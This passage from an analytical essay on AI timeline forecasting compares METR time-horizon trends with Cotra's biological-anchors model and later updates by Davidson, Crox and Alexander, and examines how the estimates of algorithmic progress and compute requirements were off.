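Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how much better they do when they can write more output tokens before they answer. Both indices let a model write at length, so a developer can raise its scores either by improving the base model or by training the model to use the extra tokens well. The mix of these two improvements in OpenAI's models may have changed over time.

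Suppose a company gains 16 index points in each of two years. In the first year, 14 points come from better use of long answers and 2 from a better base model, and in the second year these numbers are reversed. The index rises in a straight line, while the loss curve is flat and then drops sharply. GPT-4o and o3 fit the first year well. But the note is a hypothesis that METR has reviewed less than its reports, and nobody has measured the two contributions separately for the 2026 models.

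If METR is right, neither record is wrong, but the smoother one, the ECI, is more misleading for a compute forecast. One source of gains may have slowed just as another recovered, yet a forecaster who sees a straight line on the ECI may assume a single steady process. Nothing guarantees that another source of gains will arrive in time to continue the trend.

### Extending the length of tasks

METR's time horizon avoids the question of compute. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, roughly along this curve:

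chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the chance is 50%. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. If k is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the measure, notes that the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

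Understanding AI gives time horizons of 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is an 18-fold increase in 14 months, or a doubling every three and a half months. METR's original estimate, which covered a longer period, was a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a 2026 update with new and longer tasks confirmed the faster pace for recent models.

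A forecast then needs only a starting point, a doubling time and a target. From 12 hours in February 2026, the arithmetic is:

| Target task, in a person's working time | Doublings needed | Months at 3.5 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 6 | 12 |
| One month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 13 | 27 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 26 | 52 |

A forecaster who works from the horizon doesn't have to estimate how much compute a transformative model would have needed in 2020, estimate a halving time, or judge how well savings on image classifiers carry over. They also don't have to separate the effects of better methods, larger budgets and post-training, which all raise the horizon. This is an advantage for someone who doubts that old methods could reach the target with any amount of compute.

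The time horizon measurements are uncertain, but the trend is less so. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At three and a half months per doubling, even the factor of 2.3 would shift a forecast by only about four months. One untested source of possible bias is that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

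A more troubling problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The models in the recent trend are already past that range, so this can't explain why their time horizons are doubling so fast. But the result shows that the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for AI, and nobody knows how the two are related for tasks that take months.

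METR is also running out of hard tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the results depend more on choices in the analysis as models complete more of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

### What direct extrapolation still assumes

A capability trend reflects everything that drives progress, so extrapolating it assumes that all of those drivers continue. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the recent acceleration came from developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers until it used about as much compute as pretraining. Developers can do this only once, so if this explanation is right, the scale-up moved the longer trend forward by less than a year, and the slower doubling should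 return. *METR Time Horizons* likewise expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending, although it took the current pace to suggest a median of three years to artificial general intelligence.

A compute model can at least account for such a change. In Cotra's model, if budgets stop growing, affordable compute levels off and the forecast moves later. A forecaster who only has a trend line must guess how much the trend will change.

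The AI Futures model, which the AI Futures Project released at the end of 2025, is an attempt to combine the two approaches. It relates the time horizon to effective compute, estimates the horizon at which AI could take over the coding at an AI company, and simulates how much research would then speed up. The slope of the trend can therefore change when spending slows or when AI starts to help with the research. However, the model again requires an estimate of how quickly methods improve, and that rate is still disputed.

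Choosing the target still takes judgement, but a mistake in it moves the forecast date less than in Cotra's model. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, a tenfold error in the required horizon moves the date by about a year. With Cotra's rates for spending, chip prices and efficiency, a tenfold error in the required compute moves it by about two and a half years.

That comparison assumes that some time horizon on tasks like METR's would be enough for transformative AI. Transformer questions how realistic the tasks are, and the WeirdML results suggest that progress can be steadier outside the kinds of problems developers train on. A model might complete a year-long programming task with clear instructions and an automatic check, yet still be unable to run a laboratory or decide which project is worth a year of work. The forecaster would then have correctly predicted when a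 model would reach a given score, but would still not know when AI would become transformative.

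## Checking the 2020 conversion against what happened

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, so it is too early to say whether she was right. But forecasters can already compare the yearly rates she assumed with estimates of the actual rates since 2020. In the best-known comparison, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra got almost everything right except algorithmic progress, which she put at about 1.3-fold a year and he puts at about 3-fold.

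Alexander calls her date implausible because most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but this only compares her forecast with other forecasts. Checking her inputs is more useful, although the estimates of algorithmic progress are disputed.

### How far the inputs were off

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that growth in physical compute depends on spending, the price of computation and the length of training runs. Using Epoch AI's data, he estimates that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grows 10.7-fold after rounding. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow only 3.6-fold a year, with 1.3-fold from efficiency and about 2.8-fold from physical compute. On a logarithmic scale, faster algorithmic progress than they expected accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between their forecast and the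 newer estimate.

Cotra did much better on spending. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion thread from December 2025, points out that she forecast billion-dollar training runs for 2025. Two years after her report, superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train, so Cotra's figure was too high by a factor of only two or three.

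### Updating Davidson's model

Alexander's comparison draws on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's takeoff model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the updated model predicts artificial general intelligence in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox also made one change besides using Epoch AI's growth rates.

Crox also lowered the compute requirement. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and that they had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, measured against 2022 methods. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Using that assumption and starting from the 2024 systems, Crox estimated that full automation would require 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's 10^36.

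| Inputs | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original inputs | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The faster growth rates alone bring the date forward by five or six years, and the lower requirement alone by about eight. Crox's headline date of "around 2030" is the average of three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, 2027–8 and 2035. The scenarios combine different assumptions about present automation, the remaining gap and future growth. In the earliest scenario, AI automates every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

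Crox puts growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with Alexander's 10.7-fold. Both use 3-fold for algorithmic progress, so the difference comes from physical compute, about 4-fold for Crox and 3.6-fold for Alexander. Epoch AI's own figures for physical compute don't quite agree. Spending growth of 2.6-fold and a 1.35-fold improvement in compute per dollar multiply to 3.5-fold, but its direct estimate was 4.6-fold.

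The figures for the older forecasts differ more. Crox gives 2.5-fold growth for Davidson's original model, not 3.6-fold. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also give 2.5-fold, since affordable compute grows 1.87-fold and efficiency about 1.33-fold. Alexander's higher figure probably describes the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to grow faster. If so, 2.5-fold better summarizes her long-run forecast, and she underestimated growth by more than Alexander suggests.

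Crox's method also reduces the importance of past algorithmic progress. If today's systems have effective compute E, the requirement is R, and effective compute grows g-fold a year, then

years remaining = log(R/E) / log(g)

Crox set R by estimating how many orders of magnitude lie between today's systems and full automation. If past progress was slower than 3-fold a year, E is smaller than Crox thought, but R is smaller by the same factor. The date stays the same because it depends only on the remaining gap and future growth. With Crox's numbers, the gap is 5.3 orders of magnitude, which takes about five years to close at 12-fold growth a year. Davidson's model gives a slightly earlier date because AI starts to speed up research before the gap closes.

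The weak point is the 2.5% estimate, which Crox admits is hard to support with evidence. The best evidence for it came from METR's tests on research engineering problems, where the leading models of late 2024 matched human researchers when both had about four hours. Those results cover only the tasks tested, so they don't establish what share of all research tasks the models could do.

Future efficiency growth is uncertain too. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research inputs, such as researchers and experimental compute, produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Davidson assumed research inputs would grow about 18% a year before adding population growth. To reach 3-fold annual progress with the same returns, Crox had to assume that inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. If input growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, algorithmic progress would fall to about 1.7-fold, almost exactly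 the ImageNet rate. A high rate of progress between 2020 and 2025 may partly reflect a hiring and spending boom that can't continue at the same pace.

### Splitting the error

Alexander mainly blames the error in algorithmic progress on the ImageNet study. Cotra also made the rate slower herself, from 1.68-fold a year to about 1.3-fold on average, by lengthening the halving times. Because yearly rates compound, logarithms are the natural way to compare the two contributions. If the true rate is g, the share of the error that comes from lengthening the halving times is

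ln(1.68/1.3) / ln(g/1.3)

The rest comes from starting with a benchmark figure that was too slow.

| Rate taken as true | Share from longer halving times | Share from the slower benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 60% | 40% |
| 3-fold a year | 31% | 69% |
| 10-fold a year | 13% | 87% |

If the true rate was Alexander's 3-fold, Cotra's estimate would still have been far too slow had she used the ImageNet figure unadjusted. If it was 10-fold, Ho's best guess for recent progress including post-training, her adjustment hardly matters. If it was 2-fold, the bottom of Ho's interval, her adjustment caused more of the error than the ImageNet figure did.

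The true rate could even be lower than the benchmark rate. If much of the measured progress came from using old ideas at larger scale, new methods may have contributed only about 1.5-fold a year. By that standard, Cotra was right to slow the ImageNet rate but slowed it too much. Whether her reasons for slowing it were bad therefore depends on which later estimate one believes and on what that estimate measures.

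### Correcting the rate alone

Astral Codex Ten also claims that correcting only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. That holds only if the forecaster also removes her limit on how far the compute requirement can fall. For the medium-horizon network, she limited the fall to a factor of 1,000, which the requirement would have reached by 2026 if it fell 3-fold a year.

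To see roughly how much the limit matters, suppose the gap in 2020 was twelve orders of magnitude, as Alexander puts it, and physical compute keeps growing at the same rate until the gap closes.

| Physical compute per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Gap closes with no limit | Gap closes with a thousandfold limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 2042 | 2042 |
| 2.8-fold | 3-fold | 2033 | 2040 |
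| 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 2032 | 2036 |

Alexander is right if there is no limit, since the faster rate alone brings the date forward by about nine years. With the limit, the faster rate brings it forward by less than two years, because better methods can supply only three of the twelve orders of magnitude, however quickly they arrive. The dates in the first row are earlier than Cotra's median mainly because she expected growth in spending to slow.

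The thousandfold limit may well be too low. But estimates of past progress on language models aren't enough to determine how far the compute requirement for a transformative model can fall, so removing the limit is a further assumption.

### Was ImageNet an easy task?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that the benchmark rate is slow because progress looks slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and fast on hard ones. He says later research demonstrated that the difference can be an order of magnitude. He counts AlexNet as an easy task and pushing the frontier of AI as a hard one.

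The research appears to be Erdil and Besiroglu's, whose estimates did vary about tenfold between easy and hard targets. However, all of their targets were ImageNet scores, so they did not compare image classification with language or frontier AI. Most of the variation comes from the estimate for the hardest score, 88%. That estimate is a prediction from their statistical model, since nobody trained old networks to that score. When Hernandez and Brown retrained networks to a harder score than AlexNet's, the halving time barely changed.

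Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the ImageNet work, also gives a different explanation from Alexander's. Better methods get nearly all the credit at a high target because early models might need almost any amount of compute to reach it. This can happen even if researchers find improvements at a constant pace. It is a problem with expressing progress as a multiple of compute, and doesn't show that researchers have run out of simple improvements on an easy task.

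Nor is it clear that progress on ImageNet was slow. Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate was a halving time of nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, using a different method on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* started from this estimate, so a forecast could rely on ImageNet and still begin with a rate close to 3-fold. Including it splits the error into three parts:

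| Step | Change in yearly rate | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing Cotra's longer halving times | 1.3 to 1.68 | 31% |
| Using the later study of ImageNet | 1.68 to 2.5 | 48% |
| Moving from ImageNet to language models | 2.5 to 3 | 21% |

On these central estimates, the choice of study mattered more than twice as much as the choice of task. This is uncertain, because the interval around the nine-month estimate runs from 4 to 25 months and easily includes 16 months. Still, the data don't require the inference that progress is slow on easy tasks. Cotra couldn't have used the later study in 2020. She did have Hernandez and Brown's six-month halving time for translation, which was closer to later findings for language models, but there was good reason not to rely on it because it came from comparing just two systems.

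If Alexander's explanation is right, progress on frontier models should also slow once researchers have found the simple improvements there, unless each new level of capability makes more of them possible. A forecaster who uses the explanation to dismiss the old rate therefore can't extend the new one indefinitely.

### What the later figures measure

Several sources support the 3-fold figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that nearly agree, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but they don't all measure the same thing. The 8-month figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the fall in training compute. The 6-month figure comes from a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about 4-fold a year. The 7½-month figure comes from *Price of Progress*, a study that used the prices of open models and divided out the falling cost of hardware.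 Prices depend largely on what a model costs to run, which can fall without any change in the compute needed to train it.

The estimates of training compute are less certain than their agreement suggests. Ho warns in Epoch AI's February 2026 survey, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some of these estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

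These figures also describe systems that developers had already built. They are good evidence that 1.68-fold a year was a poor guide to efficiency gains in language models, but they don't establish whether the compute requirement for a transformative model also fell 3-fold a year. Alexander's statement that AI "actually got 10.7x better every year" goes further than the data, which measure compute and efficiency, not what the models can do for the economy.

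Astral Codex Ten's conclusion is still a reasonable judgement about the evidence. Language models are closer to a transformative model than image classifiers are, so a forecaster today should give more weight to the record of efficiency gains in language models. But that record is still a proxy for the gains that would apply to a transformative model.

### Warnings before the retrospective

Cotra admitted that she had studied algorithmic progress least, and nostalgebraist took this up in a critique of her report. According to Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten, nostalgebraist mainly argued that the model mostly repackaged an assumption that Moore's law, the long trend of more computation per chip, would continue. In an aside, nostalgebraist said that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on "one paper about ImageNet classifiers", and complained that Cotra had spent her time on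 the wrong things. Alexander thinks the main argument was wrong but the aside was right, because an elaborate model had turned out to depend on one or two rough guesses.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he also called Cotra's model overconfident because it treated inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress as "static singular values" rather than distributions that change over time.

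Suppose physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year, there is no limit on better methods, and a forecaster considers annual gains from those methods of 1.3-fold, 1.68-fold and 3-fold equally likely. The simplified twelve-order gap then closes in 2042, 2038 or 2033. A forecaster who uses a single middle rate gets about 2037 and leaves out the one-in-three chance of 2033. Cotra's compute requirement was a distribution, so her model produced a range of dates. But according to Alexander, it gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the current median, and including uncertainty about the rate of progress would have raised that figure.

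In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040, with probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. A shorter halving time was not one of the two changes she considered most important. She had come to think that a model could be transformative by automating most of AI research, and would not need to do nearly everything a remote worker can. Such a model would speed up AI development, which would soon produce models able to automate science in general.

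This lower bar also weakened her case for long horizons. Cotra had thought a transformative model would need to learn complicated new skills as efficiently as people do, and that this would require training on many slow examples that each used a lot of compute. A model that only had to write code and run machine learning experiments could get much of its training from short tasks with quick feedback. One reader objected that compute is often the bottleneck in AI research, so automating the researchers might speed up progress less than Cotra expected.

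She revised her forecast to a much earlier date by changing the target and the training it needed. That makes it hard to treat the halving time as the only serious mistake in the original forecast, although her revision doesn't prove the original was wrong.

### The starting requirement as the deeper fault

Yudkowsky thinks the model was unsound as a whole, not just wrong in one number. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he says he told Cotra that nobody knew the date and that "your premises are clearly false". He called her timelines too long only because people insisted that he say which way they were wrong. Another commenter doubts that Yudkowsky's own record is better, since in 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Neither Cotra's date nor 2030 has arrived, so the argument is better judged on its premises.

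*Cotra*, an index page that preserves passages from Astral Codex Ten's archive, contains a more specific criticism of how Cotra compared human engineering with the brain. Her reference points included dialysis machines and kidneys, solar panels and leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Most of these have little to do with the learning algorithms of 2020. According to the passage, they would have led to much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

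If that is right, the 2020 requirement is not firmly tied to 2020. A forecaster using the same comparisons in 2000 might have put the medium-horizon requirement at 3 × 10^34 FLOP with that year's methods. With a halving time of two years, that requirement would have fallen about a thousandfold by 2020, yet the same comparisons made in 2020 would give 3 × 10^34 again. If it fell 3-fold a year, the two figures for 2020 would differ by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The faster the assumed rate, the more the estimate depends on the choice of starting year.

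The criticism doesn't fully apply to Cotra's estimate of how much training a brain-sized model needs, which came partly from experiments on neural networks of a particular period. But while Gundlach and colleagues count the Chinchilla correction as a large efficiency gain, Cotra said in 2022 that it pushed her forecast toward more compute. She had set the model's size by comparison with the brain, and Chinchilla implied that a model of that size should train on more data than she had thought.

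Some readers were baffled that discovering a better training rule could raise the compute requirement, since the old rule was still available. The effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. A better rule for dividing compute reduces the requirement for reaching a certain loss, but it can raise the requirement for a brain-sized model given the best amount of training for its size. A measured efficiency gain lowers the requirement only in the first case, but Cotra's formula applied a fall measured at a fixed level of performance to a starting point defined by model size.

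Alexander replies that errors in the anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out and left an average close to the medium-horizon anchor. But this doesn't show that the medium-horizon anchor is correct. Astral Codex Ten also argues that a tenfold error in the horizon is small compared with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth a year, such an error moves the date by less than two years. Crox's update is a more direct test of how much the requirement matters, and it found that a lower requirement moved the date further than faster growth did.

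The record since 2020 does put one limit on the starting requirement. GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025 and did not make the world economy grow ten times faster. If it was a fair trial of what the methods of 2025 could do with that much compute, the requirement was still higher than 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Working backwards five years gives a minimum for 2020:

| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Minimum requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) |
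|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| 3-fold a year | 10^29 |
| 10-fold a year | 4 × 10^31 |

At 3-fold a year, the minimum is ten times Cotra's median of 10^28 FLOP for the lifetime anchor. At 10-fold, it also exceeds her median of 10^31 for the short-horizon network. GPT-4.5 was an imperfect test, because it used its compute inefficiently and its developers weren't training it to do every job a transformative model would have to do. Still, a forecaster who assumes a faster past rate has to give less weight to the lowest starting requirements, which makes the forecast date a little later. At 3-fold a year the effect is small, since Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight.
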